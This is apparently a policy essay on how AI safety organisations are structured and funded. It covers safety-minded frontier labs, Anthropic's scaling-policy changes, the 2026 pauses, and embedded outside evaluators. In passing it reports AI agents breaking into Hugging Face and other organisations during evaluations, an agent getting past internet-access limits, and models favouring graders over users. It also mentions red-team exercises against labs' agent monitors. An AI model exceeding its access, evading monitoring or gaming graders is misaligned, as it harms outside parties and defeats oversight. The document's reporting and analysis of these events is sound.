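| Non-profit | Serve people who can't pay; assure rivals that no owner profits | Raise large sums quickly; plan beyond its donors' next decision | AI Objectives Institute |
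| Company | Attract investors and staff quickly; grow through sales | Keep working on protection that nobody buys | Trent AI |
| Time-limited research organisation | Put a full-time team on one dataset, test or prototype, then stop | Maintain a tool or support its users afterwards | The 2025 fellowship, in a very short form |
| Public programme | Pay at national scale; change regulations; buy the result | Move quickly through ordinary procurement; win the trust of rival states | Operation Warp Speed |

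Founders don't always know at the start whether they need a non-profit or a company. Catalyze, a London incubator for AI safety organisations, let participants in its pilot programme choose either. Eleven organisations took part in the winter of 2024–25, and some had received initial funding by the time Catalyze published *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations*. Seldon Lab, a start-up programme in San Francisco, favours companies. According to Longterm Wiki, it expects security for advanced AI to become the second-largest industry in history. If that is even roughly right, private investors will fund many of these tools, and donors can concentrate on the ones that still have no buyers.

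An organisation can also change its form later. San Jose is using a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to turn the GovAI Coalition into an independent non-profit, so that it can seek donations and form wider partnerships. The city shares responsibility for the change with at least six other members of the coalition's board. A European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, decided to move its advanced AI work into a new foundation called Arq, which will be financially and operationally independent (*Advanced AI programme finds a new home*). Arq works on policy, but a toolmaker could also start inside an institution that already has staff and contacts, and leave when its work no longer fits there.

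The most impressive precedents are public programmes. Fist and colleagues cite the Human Genome Project, which helped to prevent broad patents on genetic data by putting the data in the public domain. It also spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In the US, Operation Warp Speed helped to produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, more than ten times as fast as normal.

Operation Warp Speed relied heavily on existing companies, which weakens the case for using it as a reason to found new organisations. The government promised to buy the companies' vaccines, removed regulatory delays and coordinated the work. The programme's goal was also unusually clear, since it is far easier to test whether a vaccine prevents illness than whether an AI adviser improves a government's decisions.

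New research organisations have also done well when freed from ordinary grants. Fist and colleagues report that American scientists can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and that lead researchers spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. Universities often lack the computing power and engineering teams that AI research needs. The Arc Institute, an independent non-profit, built its own team and infrastructure and released Evo 2, a model that can identify disease-causing mutations and design simple genomes. This is good evidence that a new non-profit can do demanding technical work. It is less relevant to protective tools, because Arc developed its own model and because a system that designs genomes could also help an attacker.

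### When is a new organisation better than a grant?

Most funders can pay an existing institution instead. The Sloan Foundation (2026) gave the Brookings Institution, a long-established think tank, $100,000 to test AI tools that help groups solve complex problems. An $875,000 grant supports a new programme on self-improving AI at the Institute for Security and Technology (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)*, 2026). The foundation linked to OpenAI plans to fund independent testing of AI models, with OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leading its work on AI resilience. Its grants could pay for useful tools, but a toolmaker that depends on them may find it harder to convince people that it is independent of OpenAI.

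There is often a trade-off between speed and access to users. Suppose a tool for public agencies will be useful for 24 months, until general AI models can do the same job without it.

| Route | Months before work starts | Months to build | Useful months left | Agencies reached | Agency-months of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New organisation that finds its own users | 6 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Quick grant to an institution with users | 2 | 10 | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
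| The same institution, after a 20-month application | 20 | 10 | None | 100 | 0 |
| New organisation that recruits the institution's users first | 8 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In this example, the new organisation builds faster but achieves only a fifth as much as the quick grant, because it reaches fewer agencies. If it spends two extra months recruiting the institution's users before building, it does nearly as well as the quick grant. The slow grant achieves nothing, however good the institution is. A funder should therefore find out how long an existing institution would take before deciding that a new one is necessary.

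A new organisation is the better choice when most of these conditions hold:

- Existing institutions have a conflict of interest, lack the necessary engineers or would take too long to start.
- The people who need the tool have agreed to test it, and preferably helped to design it.
- Much of the work, such as data, tests and agreements with users, will still be useful after the next model appears.
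- The organisation can switch between models from different developers.
- A funder will cover the shortfall for as long as users depend on the tool.

A negotiation tool for rival states is a strong candidate for a new organisation, since companies and agencies from either side would not be credible hosts. A service that helps hospitals install software patches is a weak candidate, because hospitals' existing suppliers and regulators could do the work if they had more money. Hobbyists have built forecasting systems that compete with the best, so a prize may be enough to get a forecasting tool built. An organisation might be needed to employ permanent staff who work with officials, turn their decisions into questions an AI can answer, and are still there when the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

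## Should an organisation founded for safety build frontier AI itself?

An organisation that builds tools on other companies' models has little say in how those companies train them. Some researchers who worry about AI have therefore founded companies to build the most capable models themselves. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has explained its reasons in the most detail. Critics object that every such company adds a competitor to the race it hopes to make safer.

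### The founders' case

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their claims, work only with large models. Researchers also have to learn how safety methods change as models grow. And if future models are very dangerous, people will probably need experiments on large models to prove it.

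A careful company may also change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He adds that the method works best for the leading company.

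A company at the front can also slow down without immediately falling behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the pause many people called for in 2023 made little sense then because researchers could learn little from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still rejects a full stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

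This reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to go fast and then pause. If researchers could learn little about safety from early models, hurrying past those models meant losing little safety research. But the argument justifies hurrying only if the company actually slows down once researchers can learn more from its models.

Safety researchers need frontier models for some of their work, but not all of it. The break-ins of 2026, described below, involved capable agents, and weaker models could hardly have revealed the same failures. Other research can start on small models, as the study by Chen and colleagues did. Researchers who need a frontier model don't have to own one if its developer gives them enough access.

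### The case against

The main objection is that another competitor leaves everyone less time. Let $r_0$ be today's estimate of the risk from a dangerous AI system, $\delta$ the proportion by which safety research lowers that risk each year, and $T$ the number of years until somebody builds the system. The risk at that point is

$$r = r_0(1-\delta)^T.$$

Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and a new lab brings the system forward from year 10 to year 8.

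| Case | Years left | Yearly fall in risk | Risk when the system arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new lab | 10 | 10% | 17.4% |
| New lab adds nothing to safety research | 8 | 10% | 21.5% |
| New lab speeds up safety research a little | 8 | 12% | 18.0% |
| New lab speeds up safety research a lot | 8 | 15% | 13.6% |

The lab breaks even if it raises the yearly fall in risk to about 12.3%, which means speeding up the whole field's safety research by nearly a quarter to make up for taking away a fifth of the time. Nobody knows how much any real lab speeds up safety research or shortens the time available for it.

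Anthropic recognised this danger early. In 2023 it wrote that it must avoid accelerating dangerous technology and that it generally didn't publish its capabilities work. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic did hold back, but only for about a year, and this didn't prevent the race. Some of its founders had also helped make the race possible while at OpenAI, where they worked out how predictably models improve with more computing power and led the work on GPT-3, an important early language model.

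Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and draws others into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, which weakens the argument for staying in front.

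Training frontier models also costs billions of dollars, and the people who provide that much usually want a return. A lab must then sell its models, which gives it a reason to release them sooner and to weaken any rule that hinders sales.

A lab can also use its safety purpose to justify capability work. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, criticises "safety-washing", in which companies present better capabilities as progress on safety. One disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models better behaved but also much easier to sell. Anthropic maintains that it was real safety research because later safety methods built on it. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't address the worry that labs have an incentive to present commercially useful work as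 safety research. A better test of a lab's priorities is how much it spends on safety work that has no commercial value.

### Five organisations compared

| Organisation | Founding purpose | Main funding | Structure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Build general AI and use it to solve other problems | Google, which bought it in 2014 | Division of Google | Merged with another Google AI team in 2023 and took on its main AI products |
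| OpenAI (2015) | Develop AI for everyone's benefit without needing a profit | Donors, then Microsoft, other investors and customers | Company under the control of a non-profit foundation | Removed the limit on investors' returns in 2025 |
| Anthropic (2021) | Do safety research on frontier models | Investors, including Amazon and Google, and customers | Company with a trust that can choose most of its directors | Dropped its commitment to pause in 2026 |
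| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Build safe superintelligence and nothing else before it | Venture capital | Private company | Lost a co-founder to Meta in 2025 |
| LawZero (2025) | Build AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Donors | Non-profit | Too new to judge |

Four of the five began partly because their founders distrusted existing developers. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, and so did Ilya Sutskever before he started Safe Superintelligence. Each new company added to the competition for researchers, chips and investment. This history is good evidence that safety concerns can increase the number of companies competing to build frontier AI, although it doesn't show how much faster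 any of them moved as a result.

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their purpose by contract. When they sold the company to Google, they got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never published the names of its members. They later sought a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team to compete better. DeepMind kept its scientific ambitions, but Google now decides how to weigh them against sales.

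Safe Superintelligence planned to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product. The plan avoids pressure from customers but not from investors, who will eventually want a return. It also keeps the technology out of public view until late in its development. In November 2025, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually.

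The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to try a different route. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would estimate whether another system's planned action was likely to cause harm, so that a developer could block the action. LawZero started with about $30 million. Anthropic raised about 2,700 times as much, $81.3 billion, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). An organisation that lives on donations can keep investors out, but it probably can't afford to train frontier models. LawZero also depends on the big labs, because its safeguard would protect people only if those labs installed it.

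### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began as a non-profit so that nobody would have a financial reason to compromise its mission. In 2019 it created a company under the non-profit's control, explaining that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than donors would give. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, so an investor who contributed $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

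In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but couldn't make the decision last, because the company depended on people who didn't accept it.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the company, saying that investors of such large sums wanted ordinary shares. Former employees and others objected, and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the limit on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owns about 26% of the company.

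OpenAI's removal of the limit on investors' returns is a fairly clear case of mission drift, since it loosened a safeguard against the profit motive when that safeguard made it harder to raise money. The limit would have mattered most if OpenAI won the race and earned enormous profits, so removing it raised the reward for winning. The foundation kept formal control and now has one of the largest charitable endowments in the world, but public officials had to help preserve what remained of the original structure.

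### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026.

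In its explanation of the new version, Anthropic (2026) says the policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But the danger thresholds turned out to be unclear. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that it was high. By the time a trial ended, stronger models were available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the security it had planned was more than any single company could achieve.

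The new policy keeps the existing safeguards whatever competitors do. It turns most of the stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also adds a risk report every three to six months and public goals for safety, which Anthropic can miss without breaking a commitment.

Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's commitment to pause was never absolute. The exceptions have widened with each version of the policy. The first let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The third reverses the default, so that Anthropic will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

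Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worry that a report admitting unacceptable risk will not alarm governments the way a real pause would, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still view the change fairly positively, because they had never thought a pause likely and prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could force it to stop. However, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe the company broke its word, and that some now consider labs' safety commitments worthless.

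Anthropic's explanation is credible, but it counts against the theory the company was founded on. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, which happens because it has rivals. The founders knew in 2021 that they would have rivals. They did foresee that the strictest measures would need government help, and they deserve some credit for admitting that they failed to get it. But the new condition for pausing, a clear lead, will seldom be met in a close race.

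The new version also changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had promised a detailed safety argument once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The threshold is now a model that can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate uses a different baseline, so it can't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, but the company may already be close.

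### When the labs' own models cause harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

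In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations. It reported a fourth incident in September, and later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites.

Building frontier AI led to these incidents, which harmed people who hadn't agreed to take part. They show that a founding commitment to safety doesn't prevent such accidents. Amodei wants every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. As Anthropic had said frontier models would, the incidents gave researchers evidence about how groups of agents fail, though its usefulness depends on what the companies do with it.

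### How much did they slow down?

Both companies held something back in the second half of 2026. Reuters reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its strongest public model.

| Company and month | What it stopped | What came before | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
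| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got past limits on its internet access | Until it trusted new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in tests | Open-ended |
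| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next model | No incident | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Concern about misuse | Until it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Most of these steps followed a failure. The delay to Anthropic's next training run is better evidence of foresight. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic's revised scaling policy did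 not require the delay, and the leaders who chose it can end it whenever they like.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. How much six weeks helps safety depends on how quickly the risk falls. If safety research lowers a 20% risk by 10% a year, six weeks lowers it to about 19.8%. At the 70% yearly rate that Bostrom assumed for the first months of a pause, six weeks would lower it to about 17.4%.

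The six-week delay is also small compared with the recent speed-up. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still produce as much progress as about 87 weeks at the old pace. In fact, smaller research projects are continuing during the delay.

A pause in releases does even less to slow AI research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding models makes the public safer from misuse in the meantime, but a lab can still use each one to build the next.

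To slow that loop, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If a lab took 120 days to train each such model and couldn't start on the next one until the wait was over, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by about 10%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would slow it by 33% to 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because the lab could keep working with its older models.

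### Restraint, or a problem of their own making?

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. OpenAI would let developers pass each capability threshold only after they had shown that their safeguards were good enough, and it says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It also wants shared standards so that careful companies don't suffer "a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause, and both companies are now asking governments or rivals to protect them from competition they helped to create.

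Some critics doubt their motives. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic called for a slower pace while preparing to sell shares. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam thinks established labs would write the rules to keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reprints a hostile article from the website ZeroHedge. His objection has some force against costly audits, which large companies can afford more easily, but less against the waiting period, which applies to models that advance the frontier and so would mostly slow the companies already in front.

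Anthropic's example has had mixed effects on other labs. Altman promised to match its pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call for a slower pace. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the ZeroHedge article, while Anthropic was holding back. Those releases may have met Google's own safety standards, but they show that one lab's restraint doesn't necessarily stop the others.

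Governments have been harder to persuade. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Critics in Beijing could cite Amodei's support for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but this is a much smaller step than agreeing to limit the pace of AI development.

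The evidence of 2026 therefore supports both sides in part. Leaders who worry about safety did give up time and sales that purely commercial companies might have kept. But their pauses were brief, mostly followed failures, and came after years in which the same companies had advanced the frontier. To justify that earlier speed, they would have to use their position at the frontier to secure lasting limits that also bind their rivals, which they haven't yet done.

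### The race without them

Nobody can observe what would have happened if these organisations had never existed, but somebody would probably have built powerful chatbots without OpenAI. In 2017, researchers at Baidu published evidence that AI improves predictably with more data and larger models, and a Google team invented the design behind today's language models. But ChatGPT clearly hurried Google, so powerful chatbots probably arrived months or years earlier than they would have without OpenAI.

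Amodei's remark that the leading labs are only a few months apart weakens both sides' arguments. If he is right, removing Anthropic might delay the frontier by only a few months, so critics may overstate how much Anthropic speeds up AI development. But a lead of a few months gives Anthropic little room to slow down alone. Anthropic could also be partly responsible for how close the race is, since rivals may invest more because it exists.

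The effect on norms is just as uncertain. Eleven other companies have adopted safety policies like Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on such policies in their laws. Without a voluntary example, governments might have done nothing, or they might have acted sooner and more strictly because no company could have assured them that it was already managing the risk.

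The case for founding a safety-minded lab is weaker today than it was when Anthropic was founded. A new lab would start well behind, so it would have no lead to give up, and the largest companies already publish safety policies for it to copy. It would still need investors and compete for chips and researchers. Unless it had a much safer way to build AI that existing labs refused to try, its founders would probably do more good by following LawZero's example or by pressing existing labs to open their models to outside researchers.

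## How do applied AI labs and research units work together?

An *applied AI lab* is an organisation or division that turns AI models into products or tools for users. A *research unit* is a team or institute that produces knowledge, such as findings, methods and strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic contain both. Applied labs and research units need each other. Outside researchers can learn only a limited amount about a frontier model unless its developer gives them access, and developers now want outsiders to check their work. But labs and research units also compete for computing power and staff, and they often disagree about what to publish and when.

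### What each side supplies

The applied lab has models, computing power, users, revenue and real failures to study. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems work against their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a finished model isn't enough, because an AI agent can do serious harm inside a company long before its release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its agents, which outsiders can't see. The attack on Hugging Face arose early in development, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it.

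The research unit supplies methods, findings, a view of which problems matter most, and judgement that doesn't depend on sales. In March 2026, a METR researcher finished a three-week attempt to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

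Some findings require applied labs and research units to work together. Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over what users ask for (Apollo, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo couldn't have studied this without access to OpenAI's training.

### Where their interests conflict

A chip running a safety experiment can't serve customers at the same time. If a lab could earn $2 an hour from each chip, lending 1,000 chips to researchers for a month would cost it about $1.4 million in revenue. Customers want answers immediately, while a study can usually wait another week, so customers tend to get the computing power unless somebody has reserved some for research.

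Researchers want to publish their evidence so that others can check it, but labs don't want to publish anything that helps their rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. How a company trained a model may be both a valuable trade secret and the best evidence of the model's risks. Labs also have fair reason to worry about security. METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

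Staff move between labs and research units, and labs can usually pay more. Researchers who hope to work for a lab, or whose friends work there, may hesitate to criticise it.

Research also takes longer than the release schedule allows. In November 2026, METR published its view of the models Anthropic had in mid-July, 16 weeks earlier. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a warning about the behaviour of a model people are already using.

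### A research unit inside a lab

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike said in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. The team planned to build AI that could do much of the research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

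The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its capacity every year, it would have had 900 by July 2025, and the team's 20 would have been about 2% of the total. It was also unclear from the wording whether the team would have a fifth of the original chips for all four years or a fixed amount of computing time to use over that period.

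The team did produce useful research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of GPT-4. On language tasks the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor. This was early evidence that a weak supervisor can get good work out of a stronger model.

But half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Longterm Wiki.

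OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams and put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of alignment research. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, as Leike had in May. The company still does alignment research, but spreads it across its teams. It also created a Safety and Security Committee, which became an independent committee of the board in September 2024 and can delay a release.

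Having a co-founder in charge didn't protect the team. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept its promise, and the team's leaders could do little except resign. It would be more useful to promise the team a share of the computing power available each quarter and let an outsider confirm the amount.

### What management research adds

Ordinary companies have a similar problem. James March (1991) distinguished *exploration*, the search for new possibilities, from *exploitation*, the improvement of what an organisation already does. Exploitation brings quicker and more certain returns, so it tends to crowd out exploration.

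Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman call a company *ambidextrous* if it manages both its existing business and breakthrough innovation. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), they compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units. More than 90% of attempts met their goals when a separate unit had its own staff, methods and culture but shared senior managers with the main business. About a quarter of the attempts made inside existing departments succeeded. Teams drawn from several departments, and teams that worked without company support, produced no breakthroughs.

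These results support giving safety researchers their own unit with a strong link to the company's leaders. However, the sample is small, and better-run companies may have been more likely to choose separate units. O'Reilly and Tushman also studied attempts to create new products, whereas a safety unit's job sometimes requires delaying one. The shared managers must then choose between the unit and their own sales targets, so the link to senior managers that helps a new product may be a weakness for safety research.

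A company must also be able to afford research that takes a long time to become profitable. AT&T funded Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor, with profits from its regulated telephone monopoly. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that publications by company scientists declined between 1980 and 2006 in a range of industries. They also found that the value of scientific research to companies fell, while the value of patents held steady.

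Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) found that companies do more research when their own inventions build on it and less when their rivals' inventions do. Frontier labs can turn a discovery about AI capabilities into a product within months, so they have little reason to cut that research. Safety methods are different because society benefits most when every developer uses them, including rivals of the lab that paid for the work. Labs still have some reason to share them, since one company's accident could bring lawsuits and regulation for all of them.

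### Research non-profits that start companies

Some non-profits move a product into a company to avoid running it alongside a research programme. Ought was a non-profit that studied how to break a hard question into small parts that people or AI could answer separately. It used this idea to build Elicit, an AI tool that helps researchers find and summarise scientific papers. In September 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Elicit raised $9 million, and Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, went on to run it.

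FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco that builds AI for scientific research, similarly moved its commercial work into a new company, Edison Scientific, in November 2025, while remaining a non-profit itself. Edison launched Kosmos, an AI system that reads papers and analyses data, priced at $200 a run.

A spin-out company can use sales and investment to maintain a tool after a grant ends, but the best researchers may leave the non-profit to join it. Donors may also pay for the risky early work while investors collect the returns, unless the non-profit keeps shares in the company. If the same people lead both organisations, the non-profit may start choosing research that suits the company. One can judge the spin-out by whether the non-profit still has its own staff, budget and research agenda a few years later.

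### A lab that starts an applied company

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps scientists understand diseases and design drugs. In 2021 the lab released the code and a free database of predictions. Later that year Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs to use the technology for drug discovery. Demis Hassabis became its chief executive while continuing to lead DeepMind. In January 2024 Isomorphic announced partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion.

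Four months later, the two organisations published AlphaFold 3 in Nature without its code. Other scientists could use it through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial use. More than 1,000 people signed a letter objecting that they couldn't properly check or build on the work. The code came out in November 2024, for non-commercial use only.

Isomorphic gave DeepMind's research a direct route to patients, and a research lab alone would have struggled to run drug programmes. But once Isomorphic could earn money from the research, publishing everything became more costly. The six-month delay did limited harm, but a similar delay could matter much more for a safety method that other developers need before their next release.

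### Independent units without a product

Some research units are independent of the labs and don't sell anything. Forethought, which made several of the proposals discussed earlier, is a non-profit company in Oxford that studies how to prepare for superintelligence. Private donors fund it, and it shares its results with companies, policymakers and the public. It can criticise a lab without losing access it depends on, because its strategy work requires little confidential information from labs. However, it can't see what happens inside the labs, and they are free to ignore its advice.

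METR and Redwood have to work much more closely with AI companies because they examine the companies' models and how the companies use them. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and separated from it in December 2023. METR acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had worked informally with labs that gave it computing credits. By August 2026 it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, which makes it less dependent on donated credits.

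Funding doesn't guarantee researchers enough time with the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, had six days to investigate on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

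### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. These *embedded evaluators* would work inside the company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

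Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and pays it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If five labs each paid $20 million a year into a fund and an independent board chose the evaluators, no lab could punish a critical report by hiring a different evaluator. A lab could still leave a voluntary fund, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

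By mid-October Anthropic had admitted a team from METR. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, although Anthropic can remove confidential details. METR has the highest level, with access close to an employee's and publishing rights similar to the middle level's.

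OpenAI named four assessors in November, a month after it fired three employees. OpenAI said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed it fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either way the firings could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

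The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors. Apollo will test four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to undermine human control and that OpenAI's monitoring would detect any model that tried. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
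|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
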